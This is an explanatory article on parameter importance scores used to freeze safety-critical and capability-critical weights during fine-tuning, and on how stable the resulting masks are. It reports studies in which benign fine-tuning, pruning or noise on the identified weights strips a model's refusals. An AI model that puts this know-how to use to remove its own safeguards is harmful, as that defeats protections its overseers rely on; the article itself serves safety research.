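# How stable are the parameter importance scores used to protect model behaviour during fine-tuning?

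## How importance scores are used to protect a model during fine-tuning

A parameter importance score estimates how much a behaviour of a neural network depends on one of the network's parameters. Engineers first used these scores to shrink networks by deleting the lowest-scoring parameters. Researchers now also use them to protect behaviours of language models, such as refusing harmful requests, during fine-tuning. They identify the parameters that a behaviour seems to depend on and keep them fixed while training the rest of the model. This protection depends on identifying the right parameters, so it matters whether repeating the measurement with other examples, with another scoring method or at a later time produces the same list.

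A language model is a program that continues text. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion weights, most of them in large tables called weight matrices. Each weight in a matrix multiplies one incoming number.

Training finds values for these numbers. The developer shows the model a piece of text and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the model gave the correct continuation a low probability. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. A routine called an optimiser then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats many times. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of the same process, using a small dataset to adapt a finished model to a particular job. By then the model has usually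 had safety training, which teaches it to refuse requests such as help with fraud.

### What further training damages

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the model's earlier behaviour depends on. Unless the new dataset includes examples of that behaviour, such as refusals or old tasks, the training loss does not penalise changes to it.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the new data are harmless. In an early and widely cited paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets. Both models then answered more harmful requests than before, though the effect was weaker than after training on harmful examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same pattern for training on school mathematics problems.

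In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. General ability also fell. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, dropped from 68.6 to 55.0, and after 5,000 examples it was 28.0, close to guessing. Guo and colleagues call the early loss of ability mild, which it is compared with the loss of safety, but nearly 14 points is still a large drop for 100 examples. The damage depends heavily on how freely the weights can move. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices, the attack success rate was 2.4% after the same 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

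Fine-tuning can erase a model's old abilities even when the new material is trivial. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) taught a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 150 invented facts, using a learning rate chosen to put its old abilities under stress. The model learned nearly all the facts, but its accuracy on the worst of three multiple-choice tests of old abilities fell from 0.577 to 0.263, close to the score of about 0.25 expected from guessing.

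### Five steps from examples to frozen weights

To protect a behaviour, researchers choose examples of it, score every parameter on them, and rank the parameters by score. They then freeze a chosen top percentage and train the rest. An imaginary weight can illustrate each step. Its value is 0.03, and it is in a row of 4,000 weights in a middle layer.

The examples make up the calibration set. For safety, they are usually harmful requests paired with refusals. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which brought this kind of scoring to safety research, used 420 harmful instructions and a Llama 2 model's refusals. Other calibration sets are smaller. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) used 128 examples at a time to score single weights, and Aguilar used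 12 short prompts to rank the weights of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The developer of the imaginary model picks 128 requests.

A common importance score is the gradient-times-weight score, also called the SNIP score. It is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, averaged over the examples. The imaginary weight's gradient is 0.2 on one request, which gives 0.006, and −0.1 on another, which gives 0.003. The average over all 128 requests is 0.004.

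The developer can interpret that figure only by comparing it with the scores of other weights, and the choice of comparison group affects the outcome. Wei and colleagues rank each weight only against the others in its row, where the imaginary weight comes 35th. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, rescale the scores within each layer before ranking, because gradients are larger in some layers and weights from those layers would dominate a single list of raw scores.

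A cut at the top 1% selects 40 weights in the row, including this one, but a cut at 0.5% would leave it out. The list of selected weights is the mask. No theory fixes the percentage, and published choices vary widely. Lin and colleagues freeze 1% of the parameters. Aguilar freezes all the attention weights, which move information between positions in the text, plus 35.2% of the feed-forward weights, which process each position separately. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains its method, Safety Preserving Adaptation, with a top 1% cut, but its experiments trained only the lowest-scoring 10% of parameters and froze everything else. For a 1% mask, the ranking has to identify the few weights that matter most, but for a 90% mask it only has to identify some weights that matter little.

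Many safety methods then remove weights that also matter for ordinary tasks. A model must understand a request for help with fraud before it can refuse it, so many weights score high on both refusals and ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues therefore rank the weights again on harmless instructions and remove the top scorers from the safety list. The remaining weights form a utility-isolated safety region. If the imaginary weight ranks 900th on harmless instructions, it stays on the list.

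Freezing itself is a matter of one multiplication. Write m = 1 for a weight in the mask and m = 0 for any other. Then at every training step

new value = old value + (1 − m) × update.

Lin and colleagues apply the mask to the optimiser's final update, not just to the gradient, because many optimisers also shrink every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Masking only the gradient would let this shrinkage change the frozen weights. In the example, the first update would have changed the weight from 0.03 to 0.0299. The mask cancels that update, and the weight is still 0.03 when training ends, while 3,960 others in its row have changed.

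If the developer had drawn another 128 requests, the average might have been 0.0038 and the rank 45, and the weight would then have been free to change during fine-tuning.

### Who uses the rankings

Safety freezing is the most direct use of importance scores. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, score units of the network on safety data and on harmless data, then freeze the 7.5% they classify as safety-critical. Researchers don't agree on how large a unit should be. Li and colleagues describe methods that identify a "safety region" made up of single weights, neurons (whole rows or columns of a matrix), the added LoRA matrices, or several consecutive layers. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that freezing layers largely preserved refusals in some models under light harmful fine-tuning but failed under heavier training.

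Other researchers let the fine-tuning run and repair the model afterwards. That this works at all suggests that the damage is often shallow; Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with ten safety examples after the 100-example training. The repair methods use importance scores to decide where to intervene:

- Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, build a reference model with exaggerated safety behaviour, mark its safety-critical neurons, and transplant them into the fine-tuned model in layers where the corresponding neurons have changed most.
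- Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, undo a fine-tuning change when it runs against the direction in which safety training moved the weight and the weight also has a high Fisher score (based on squared gradients) on harmful requests. They then adjust the remaining changes to make up for lost task performance.
- Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, add "patches", or sets of weight changes, to a finished model, and use gradient-times-weight scores to choose which entries of each patch must survive.
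- *SLDR* (2026) scores whole layers by their effect on refusal and aims the recovery training at the strongest.

An error in the ranking is easier to correct here than in freezing, because the developer can test the repaired model and try again with another cut. With freezing, a developer who discovers after a long training run that the mask was wrong has to repeat the run.

Researchers use the same procedure, with a different calibration set, to preserve capabilities. Lin and colleagues train models on mathematics, logic, programming and dialogue in successive stages, and freeze weights so that a later stage does not overwrite what the model learned in an earlier one. Aguilar's invented-facts experiment is another example. These studies don't concern refusals, but they also use a small set of examples to choose a small set of weights, and some of them measure the stability of that choice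 more carefully than the safety papers do.

### Deleting a weight and protecting a weight

Most of these scores come from pruning, which removes parts of a network to reduce its memory use and computing time. A good pruning score estimates the damage from setting a weight to zero. The gradient-times-weight score approximates the resulting change in the loss. The Wanda score, which multiplies a weight's size by the size of its input, estimates the change in the layer's output.

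Fine-tuning usually changes a weight slightly rather than setting it to zero, and the damage from a small change can be very different from the damage from removal. Suppose two weights, 0.5 and 0.001, each multiply an input of 2. Removing the first changes the output by 1.0 and removing the second changes it by 0.002, so a pruning score ranks the larger weight far higher. But if fine-tuning adds 0.01 to each weight, each change shifts the output by 0.02. Aguilar points out that the effect of an update depends on the input and what happens downstream, not on the weight's current size. Aguilar's score for transformers, the drift-value, leaves out the weight's size for this reason.

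The argument assumes that training moves all weights by similar amounts, which is only roughly true of modern optimisers. Qi and colleagues, in the paper on Safety Preserving Adaptation, object that some older scores assume every weight moves equally far, while others assume each weight moves in proportion to its size. They instead estimate the movement using a standard deviation computed from the model's weights. Every protection score therefore relies on a guess, often unstated, about how far each weight will move.

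Deleting weights can show that a behaviour depends on them, but not that freezing them will protect it. Such weights can be a poor choice when only a limited number can be frozen. When Wei and colleagues removed about 3% of the weights in a Llama 2 chat model, the attack success rate rose from zero to over 90%, which is strong evidence that the refusals depended on those weights. Yet freezing the weights they had identified protected the refusals only against light fine-tuning. They suspect that training created new pathways that bypass the original mechanism. Aguilar points out that a frozen neuron's output can also drift, because its inputs come from parts of the network that keep changing. Pruning scores still have some use for freezing, since a Wanda mask preserved somewhat more of the old ability than a random one in Aguilar's main language-model test.

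### Four meanings of "stable"

To call a ranking stable is to say that it survives some change, and researchers vary different things.

Researchers may keep the model and the scoring method the same and change the calibration data. Li and colleagues require any real safety region to have "convergent identifiability", meaning that the method should identify the same parameters whichever safety dataset it uses.

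Researchers may keep the same model and data but change the scoring method. Some disagreement is expected, because a Wanda score and a drift value estimate different things, and two methods can both work while ranking the weights differently.

Researchers may compare importance scores from separately trained models that have the same architecture but different random starting values or a different order of training data. Weights in the same position may not have the same function in both models, so low agreement between the two sets of scores may be weak evidence about the quality of either.

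Or they may follow a single model through training and recompute the ranking as the weights change.

Scores used for protection most need to be stable across calibration data and training time. A developer protecting one model doesn't need its mask to fit a separately trained model, or two scoring methods to agree, provided that the chosen method works. But the 128 calibration requests stand in for every harmful request that users might send. If another 128 would have produced a substantially different mask, then part of the mask reflects the sample, and some of the weights that other refusals depend on may be left free to change. The mask may still work, since a model may have several sets of weights that would each protect refusals if frozen, but this sensitivity to the sample removes the simplest reason for trusting any one of them.

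The usual mask is static, meaning that the developer computes it once before training and uses it throughout. Lin and colleagues argue that importance changes during training, so a static mask keeps protecting weights that no longer matter and misses others that have become important. They propose recomputing the mask every 500 steps. This may not preserve refusals, because the new scores come from gradients on the current training data. Those scores reflect which weights matter for the new tasks, and the old refusals may depend on other weights.

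## What each score estimates and where its noise comes from

Each importance score estimates the effect of changing a weight, but scores differ in the change they consider and in where the effect is measured, such as the loss or a layer's output. Researchers compute the scores from a sample of examples, so each one contains random error. The size of that error depends on the formula and the number of examples.

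### The gradient-times-weight score

Take a weight w with gradient g, the slope of the loss at the weight's current value. If the slope stayed the same all the way down to zero, deleting the weight would change the loss by −g × w. The real loss is curved, and Taylor's theorem adds a correction:

loss after deletion = current loss − g × w + ½ × h × w²

Here h is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, at some point between zero and w. The score drops the correction and the sign, which leaves |g × w|. For the hypothetical weight of 0.03, a gradient of 0.2 implies that deletion would lower the loss on that request by 0.006. The score is 0.006 without the sign, so a weight whose removal would help ranks the same as one whose removal would do equal harm.

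In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues derived the formula this way for whole output channels of image networks. They left out the correction mainly because it takes a lot of computation. They also found that pruning by the absolute change gave better accuracy than pruning by the signed change.

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) derived the same expression differently and gave the score its other name. It multiplies each weight w by a factor c, which is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is removed. Setting each c to 0 in turn would take one run through the data per weight, so *SNIP* lets c vary continuously and computes how fast the loss changes as c moves slightly away from 1. Because the effective weight is c × w, this rate is g × w, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows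 explicitly. One forward and one backward pass give the rate for all weights at once.

This second derivation shows that the score is based on shrinking every weight by the same small percentage, so a weight of 0.5 moves ten times as far as a weight of 0.05. The estimate is accurate for a change that small, but using it to predict the effect of deleting weights is extrapolation.

The score also depends on the choice of loss. Wei and colleagues use the negative log-probability of a response given its prompt. On safety data the response is a particular refusal, so the score measures how much the probability of that exact wording depends on the weight. A weight that only affects the choice between "I cannot" and "I am unable to" could score high without affecting whether the model refuses. Wei and colleagues also prepared a version of their dataset that keeps only the opening judgement, such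 as "I am sorry", because those first words strongly affect what follows.

### Averaging before or after the absolute value

The formula above covers one example, but a calibration set has many. Lee and colleagues average the loss over a batch, take the gradient of that average, and then take the absolute value. Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example and then average. Both versions are called SNIP, but they can rank the same weights in opposite orders.

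Suppose two weights both have the value 0.5, and the calibration set has two examples. The first weight has gradients of +2 and −2, and the second has +0.6 and +0.6. If we average the gradients before taking the absolute value, the first weight's gradients cancel and it scores 0, while the second scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If we take the absolute value on each example before averaging, the first weight scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the second still scores 0.3.

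This kind of cancellation is normal in a trained model. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero for every weight, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. The gradients on single examples are not zero, but they point in different directions and cancel, so averaging g × w before taking the absolute value gives a score close to zero. Molchanov and colleagues show that if the values of g × w are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, taking the absolute value before averaging gives σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The score then measures the spread of the gradients. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, scored attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and called the absolute value "crucial" for this reason. Wei and colleagues follow them in taking the absolute value before averaging.

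Lee and colleagues could average gradients first because they score a network at its random initial weights, where the average gradient is usually far from zero. Averaging first is much riskier on a finished chat model, and riskier still when the model itself generated the calibration refusals, as in the work of Wei and colleagues. For text sampled at random from a model, the gradients of the model's own loss average to exactly zero, whatever its weights. To the extent that the refusals resemble such samples, an average-first score would consist mostly of sampling error.

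Under the bell-curve assumption, an average-first score whose true value is zero varies between calibration sets by about three quarters of its typical size. Adding examples would not make the ranking more stable, because it would shrink the score and its variation by the same proportion. An absolute-first score computed on 128 examples varies by only about 7% of its typical size.

The two orders also estimate different things. Averaging first estimates the change in the average loss, while taking absolute values first estimates the typical size of the change on a single example. The second seems better for protecting refusals, because making one refusal more likely does not compensate for losing another.

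### Scores that assume other changes

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed the Wanda score to do without gradients. Each output of a weight matrix is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Deleting the weight that connects input j to output i removes the term W × x from that sum at every token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Sun and colleagues combine these changes over all calibration tokens:

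Wanda score = |W| × √(sum of x² over all tokens)

When a single weight is deleted, its Wanda score is exactly how far the matrix's output moves. The formula includes nothing about the rest of the network, so equal changes to different outputs count equally. The input factor matters because language models above roughly six billion parameters have a few features about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight applied to one of these features can contribute more than a large weight elsewhere. When Wei and colleagues apply Wanda to refusals, they count only the response tokens.

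Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, started from protection instead of deletion. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, lets every weight move but charges for the movement. While the network learns a new task B, training minimises

loss on B + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (w − w*)²

Here w* is the weight's value after the old task, λ sets the overall strength, and F is the weight's Fisher information. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for important weights. In their tests on handwritten digits, penalizing every weight equally left the network too little freedom to learn the new task, while the Fisher-weighted penalty let it learn the new task and still perform the old one.

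The penalty squares the distance a weight moves because the slope of the loss is zero at a minimum. The first-order term of the Taylor expansion therefore vanishes, and the loss rises by half the second derivative times the squared distance. Near a minimum, the Fisher information equals that second derivative but can be computed from first derivatives alone. The empirical Fisher score estimates the Fisher information by averaging the squared gradient, g², over the calibration examples. The score doesn't include the distance, so ranking weights by it alone assumes that every weight moves equally far.

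Squaring each gradient before averaging also prevents cancellation, so the two example weights score 4 and 0.36. But an example with ten times the usual gradient then counts as much as a hundred ordinary ones, which makes the average harder to estimate from a small set of examples.

Freezing the top-scoring weights amounts to giving them an infinite penalty for moving and the rest none. This makes errors in the scores matter more. With a graded penalty, a slightly wrong F makes the penalty slightly wrong, but with a mask the same error can turn a fixed weight into a free one. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 images were enough for reasonable confidence in a converged Fisher estimate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. This suggests that such estimates are good enough to set a graded penalty, but they may not be good enough to determine which weights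 fall just inside a cutoff.

The Expected Safety Impact of Qi and colleagues replaces both parts of the gradient-times-weight score:

Expected Safety Impact = |σ × gradient of S|

S is the average safety of the model's answers to harmful requests, as scored by a second model, the judge. The judge can score any refusal as safe, so S isn't tied to one exact wording. But the model writes its answers by picking one token at a time, and a discrete pick has no gradient. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each pick with a smooth blend of the possible tokens, so the gradient can pass from the judge back to the model's weights.

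The standard deviation σ is used as a proxy for how far a weight is likely to move. A single weight in a finished model has only one value, so σ has to be calculated over a group of weights. If the group is the whole matrix, every weight in it has the same σ, and the gradient alone determines how the weights rank within the matrix.

Expected Safety Impact averages the gradient over the samples before taking the absolute value, so effects on different requests can cancel. They need not cancel completely, because training minimised a quantity other than S, and the rankings were informative in practice. Qi and colleagues added random noise to the 1% of weights with the highest Expected Safety Impact in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. Noise in the top 1% by gradient-times-weight score raised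 it to 37.6%, and noise in a random 1% raised it to 15.6%. Adding noise resembles fine-tuning more than deleting weights does, although fine-tuning, unlike noise, pushes weights in consistent directions.

Aguilar derives the drift-value from the same matrix output as Wanda, but adds a small amount δ to the weight instead of deleting it. The output then moves by δ × x, whatever the weight's value. Aguilar squares this, averages it over the tokens, and multiplies by a squared gain r², which estimates how strongly a change in that output carries through the next step of the network. With the same δ for every weight, δ drops out of the ranking:

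drift-value = r² × average of x²

The derivation assumes that updates have equal size and independent random signs, so that their effects neither reinforce nor cancel each other on average. It also assumes that input size and gain vary independently, and that the model is at a minimum for the old task where all disturbances of the same size do equal harm. In the last matrix of each feed-forward block, the gain is the same for every output, so all weights applied to the same input feature get the same score and the mask consists almost entirely of whole columns. Aguilar also tried a variant that doesn't assume input size and gain are independent, but results over 27 random seeds gave no reason to replace the simpler score.

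| Score | Formula for one weight | Change it assumes | Where it measures the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-weight | Average absolute value of g × w | Deletion, or shrinkage in proportion to size | Loss on each example |
| Wanda | Size of w × size of its input feature | Deletion | Output of the weight's own matrix |
| Empirical Fisher | Average of g² | An equal small move for every weight | Loss near a minimum |
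| Expected Safety Impact | Absolute value of σ × average safety gradient | A move of about one standard deviation | Judged safety of the answers |
| Drift-value | r² × average of x² | An equal small move with a random sign | Output after the next step |

### Noise from the calibration sample

Every score computed from examples varies slightly with the examples used. If the score is an average, its typical error is the standard deviation across examples divided by the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

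The imaginary weight had an average score of 0.004 over 128 requests. If its scores on single requests have a standard deviation of 0.003, the typical error in that average is 0.003 / √128, or about 0.00027. The second draw gave 0.0038, a difference of 0.0002, which is within the typical error. With 512 requests, the error would be about 0.00013.

Such an error matters only when the weight is close to the cutoff. In the example, the top 40 weights in the row enter the mask, and a drop of 0.0002 moved the weight from rank 35 to rank 45. Scores near the cutoff differ by less than the error, so the weights there swap places from one calibration set to the next. The error is too small to remove a weight scoring 0.02 from the mask or to add one scoring 0.0001. Four swaps replace a tenth of the row's 40 weights in the mask.

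Swaps of this kind may do little harm, because the swapped weights have nearly equal estimated importance. In Aguilar's main language model, the top 35.2% of feed-forward weights held between 89% and 96% of the total drift-value, so the weights just outside the mask each held little of it. Swaps at a 1% cutoff could do more harm, because weights that narrowly miss it can still be among the highest-scoring in the model.

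The square-root rule covers only random error. If all 128 requests concern fraud, then after a thousand more like them the ranking will be very precise for fraud but may still miss the weights that matter for refusing to write malware. Near-duplicate requests also add less information than the same number of independent requests, so the true error is larger than the formula gives.

### Why scores built from input activity should vary less

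For a matrix with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, a gradient-based score needs a separate estimate for each of the 16 million weights. Wanda needs only 4,000 estimates, one for the size of each input feature, because the other factor in its score is the weight itself, which is known exactly. The drift-value needs the same 4,000 feature sizes and a gain for each output.

The smaller number helps because more data go into each estimate. Aguilar computed both kinds of score from the same 12 short prompts. These provided 12 gradients per weight to average for the Fisher score, one for each prompt, and 268 token positions for the drift-value. Neighbouring tokens resemble one another, so the 268 positions are not all independent observations, but they still contain more information than the 12 gradients.

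Cancellation also makes gradients less stable than input activity. At a single token, a weight's gradient is the input x multiplied by the gradient at the output. A prompt's gradient is the sum of these products over its tokens. Large products of opposite sign can nearly cancel, so a slightly different prompt can change the sum a lot. Wanda and the drift-value measure input activity with a sum of squares, whose terms cannot cancel.

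Pruning experiments give some support. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients to the Wanda score and pruned a 3-billion-parameter model 30 times at each of several calibration sizes. The pruned models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, varied more with the full method than with plain Wanda or a version that left gradients out of the score. The full method also needed more calibration data to beat that version. However, *OPTIMA* (2025) found that Wanda's perplexity on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fluctuated rather than settling as the calibration set grew from 32 to 256 samples. Variation between draws was still small, with perplexity averaging 23.47 and a standard deviation of 0.11 over five draws of 128 samples. Perplexity is only indirect evidence about rankings, since two different selections can produce equally good models, but Aguilar's direct comparison also found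 that drift-value masks agreed better between calibration draws than Fisher masks.

A bad score can easily have low variation. Ranking weights by absolute value alone uses no calibration data, so it returns the same list whatever the text. When Sun and colleagues pruned half the weights of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with this ranking and to 54.2% with Wanda. Wanda has a milder form of the same limitation. Its scores depend on the text only through the feature sizes, so if the same few features are large on all texts, a Wanda mask will be stable partly because it contains little information about refusals.

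### One list or many

Researchers also differ in which weights they rank against each other. Lee and colleagues rank all the weights in the network together and keep those with the highest scores. Qi and colleagues do the same for models of up to 235 billion parameters, which are too large to sort at once. They estimate a cutoff from about 1% of the weights in each layer, set it somewhat low, go through the layers one at a time discarding weights that score below it, and sort the rest exactly.

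Ranking raw scores from all layers in a single list favours layers with large gradients, which led Lin and colleagues to rescale theirs. If two layers have 1,000 weights each and scores in the first are ten times those in the second, the first layer would probably take all 20 places in a top 1% list. Molchanov and colleagues, like Michel and colleagues, deal with this by dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. This removes accidental differences of scale, but also any real difference in importance between layers.

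The row-by-row ranking that Wei and colleagues use comes from Sun and colleagues, who found it consistently better than ranking by layer when pruning language models. They saw no such advantage in image classifiers and advise caution in choosing the comparison group. Their result may not carry over to freezing, because an output stops working when nearly all its weights are pruned but works as before when they are frozen. Freezing 40 weights in every row also uses part of the mask on rows that may be unrelated to refusals.

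Ranking weights within each row, rather than in a single list, affects noise in two opposing ways. All the weights in a row share the same output gradient, so if a new set of requests makes that gradient larger, every gradient-based score in the row rises. The order within the row hardly changes, but in a single list the row's weights would move above weights from other rows. Ranking by row removes this shared error. However, it also creates a separate cutoff in every row, 4,000 of them in the example matrix, and each has its own near-ties. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the score, so it has to be measured.

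### What the scores leave out

A first-order score can misjudge the effect of large changes to a weight. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as (w − 0.5)² and the weight is at 0.5. The gradient and the score are both zero, but deleting the weight by setting it to zero would raise the loss by 0.25. Taking absolute values for each example reduces this problem, because single examples have non-zero gradients even at a minimum. The problem is also less serious for freezing than for pruning, since fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little. Over many thousands of steps, however, small moves can add up until the original gradient no longer predicts the change in loss well.

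Interactions between weights are harder to deal with. If two weights change together, by a and b, the change in the loss includes a term proportional to a × b. Scores that treat weights one at a time leave this term out. A model with eight billion weights has about 32 billion billion pairs of weights. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, used second derivatives but ignored the interactions, and its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, took them into account.

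Ignoring the pairs makes surprisingly little difference to accuracy in pruning. Sun and colleagues show that dropping all the pair terms between inputs from the formula in SparseGPT, a more elaborate method, gives Wanda. At 50% pruning of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy was 54.9% with SparseGPT and 54.2% with Wanda. Wanda did slightly better on some larger models, even though SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. This result is only weak evidence about fine-tuning, because these pairs are all within one matrix, while fine-tuning changes weights in every layer at once and in coordinated directions.

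*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) shows that removing any set of attention heads increases the loss by at most the sum of their first-order scores plus a quadratic term. This bound is useful when the quadratic term is small, which becomes less likely as more heads change. The paper also notes that two heads with very different attention patterns can receive similar scores, so similar scores don't imply similar functions.

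Redundancy, where several parts of a network can do the same job, is the interaction that matters most for protection. Michel and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from a translation model. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and removing four of those eight improved it. But when they removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, quality fell sharply after about 20% of the heads were gone.

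A safety mask could fail in the same way. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to produce a refusal. Neither matters much while the other works, so both may get low scores and be left out of the mask. Fine-tuning can then damage both, even though freezing either one might have preserved the refusal.

Better estimates of single-weight importance would not necessarily fix this. Michel and colleagues also removed heads in order of their measured individual effects, which a first-order score only approximates, but removing them in order of the approximate score gave better results.

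## How agreement between two selections is measured

To test whether an importance ranking is stable, researchers compute it at least twice and compare either the masks or the complete rankings. With the usual measures of agreement, the same score can mean near-perfect agreement in one experiment and chance-level agreement in another.

### Overlap between two masks

The overlap of two masks, or IoU (intersection over union), is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Statisticians also call it the Jaccard index. It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that share no weights.

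In the imaginary row of 4,000 weights, a 1% cut selects 40. If a second calibration set replaces four of them, the masks share 36 weights and together contain 44, so the IoU is 36/44, or 0.82. More generally, if two masks of equal size share a fraction s of their weights,

IoU = s / (2 − s)

The IoU of two masks is lower than the fraction of weights they share. An IoU of 0.5 means the masks share two thirds of their weights, and an IoU of 0.33 means they share half.

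The IoU doesn't depend on how far a weight is from the cutoff. Replacing the weight ranked 40th with the one ranked 41st lowers the IoU exactly as much as replacing the top weight with the bottom one. The IoU is also always below 1 when the masks differ in size. If removing the weights that matter for ordinary tasks leaves 40 weights in one mask and 30 in the other, the IoU is at most 0.75.

### What chance alone produces

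Two random masks also overlap. Suppose each freezes a fraction f of N weights. Any weight in the first mask has probability f of being in the second, so the masks share about f² × N weights. Together they contain about (2f − f²) × N, which gives

chance IoU = f² / (2f − f²) = f / (2 − f)

The expected IoU of two random masks is about 0.005 when each freezes 1% of the weights, and 0.21 at the 35.2% that Aguilar uses for feed-forward weights. At 90%, the fraction frozen in the Safety Preserving Adaptation experiments, it is 0.82, the same as in the row where only four of 40 weights changed. Any two 90% masks share at least 80% of the weights, so their IoU can't be below 0.80. Overlaps at different cutoffs therefore can't be compared directly.

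The problem is familiar from feature selection, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing a few useful variables, such as genes, from a long list. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for chance by subtracting the expected number of shared items:

index = (shared − expected) / (mask size − expected)

For two masks of equal size, the chance-corrected agreement is (s − f) / (1 − f), where s is the share of one mask's parameters that the other also selects and f is the fraction of all parameters that each mask selects. It is 1 for identical masks and about 0 for random ones, whatever the value of f. An intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5 corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of 0.66 when each mask selects 1% of parameters, and 0.49 when each selects 35.2%.

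*An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes this index and the IoU as the most widely accepted measures for top-ranked lists. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, checked 15 measures against five requirements, and the IoU failed only the correction for chance. They propose a measure that meets all five requirements, equals Kuncheva's index when the selections are the same size, and still works when they are not. They suggest treating values below 0.40 as poor and above 0.75 as excellent, but this scale comes from studies of agreement between raters, so 0.75 may not be good enough for a safety mask.

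At a 1% cut, correcting for chance hardly changes the measured agreement, and two masks can overlap far more than chance predicts while still sharing few of their weights. In a matrix of 16 million weights, each mask holds 160,000, and two random masks share about 1,600, give or take 40. Masks that shared 8,000 would be far outside that range, yet 95% of the weights in each would be missing from the other.

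The formula also assumes that random masks are spread evenly over the model. Suppose two methods each select their entire 1% at random from the same tenth of the weights. Their masks then freeze 10% of that part and overlap by about 0.05, ten times the chance level given by the formula, even though the methods agree only on which tenth to select from. A fairer control uses random masks that select the same number of weights in each matrix as the real masks, as Aguilar does in the training experiments.

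### Why ten masks seem to agree so little

Li and colleagues extend the IoU to any number of masks by dividing the number of weights in all of them by the number in at least one. Adding a mask never increases the first number or decreases the second, so this joint overlap can't rise. For example, if each of ten masks independently has an 88% chance of including a certain weight, the chance that all ten include it is 28%.

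The overlap expected by chance also depends on mask size. Ten random 1% masks have a joint overlap of about 10⁻¹⁹, while ten random 90% masks have a joint overlap of 0.35.

Li and colleagues report a joint overlap of 0.29 for ten gradient-times-weight masks at a 1% cut. Simple counting shows that any two of these masks share at least a third of their weights. The masks are equal in size, because each takes the same percentage of every matrix.

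If the union of the ten masks contains 1,000 weights, then 290 are in all ten masks, and each of the other 710 is in between one and nine. Counting each weight once for every mask that contains it gives a total of ten times the size of one mask.

- The 290 common weights contribute 10 × 290 = 2,900.
- The other 710 contribute at least 1 × 710 = 710 and at most 9 × 710 = 6,390.

The total is between 3,610 and 9,290, so each mask holds between 361 and 929 weights. The 290 common weights make up 80% of a mask of 361 weights and 31% of a mask of 929. The union of 1,000 weights is at most 2.8 times the size of one mask (1,000/361).

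The same counts give the average overlap between pairs of masks. Ten masks form 45 pairs, and a weight in m masks is shared by m × (m − 1) / 2 of those pairs. If each of the 710 weights is in four masks, six pairs share it. An average pair then shares 290 + 710 × 6/45, or about 385 weights. Each mask holds 574 weights, so the pair's union is 2 × 574 − 385 = 763, and the IoU is 385/763 = 0.50. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, with the 710 weights spread evenly over the masks and pairs.

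| Masks holding each of the other 710 weights | Size of one mask | Share of a mask common to all ten | Weights shared by an average pair | Pairwise IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | 80% | 290 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 503 | 58% | 337 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 574 | 51% | 385 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 716 | 41% | 527 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 929 | 31% | 858 | 0.86 |

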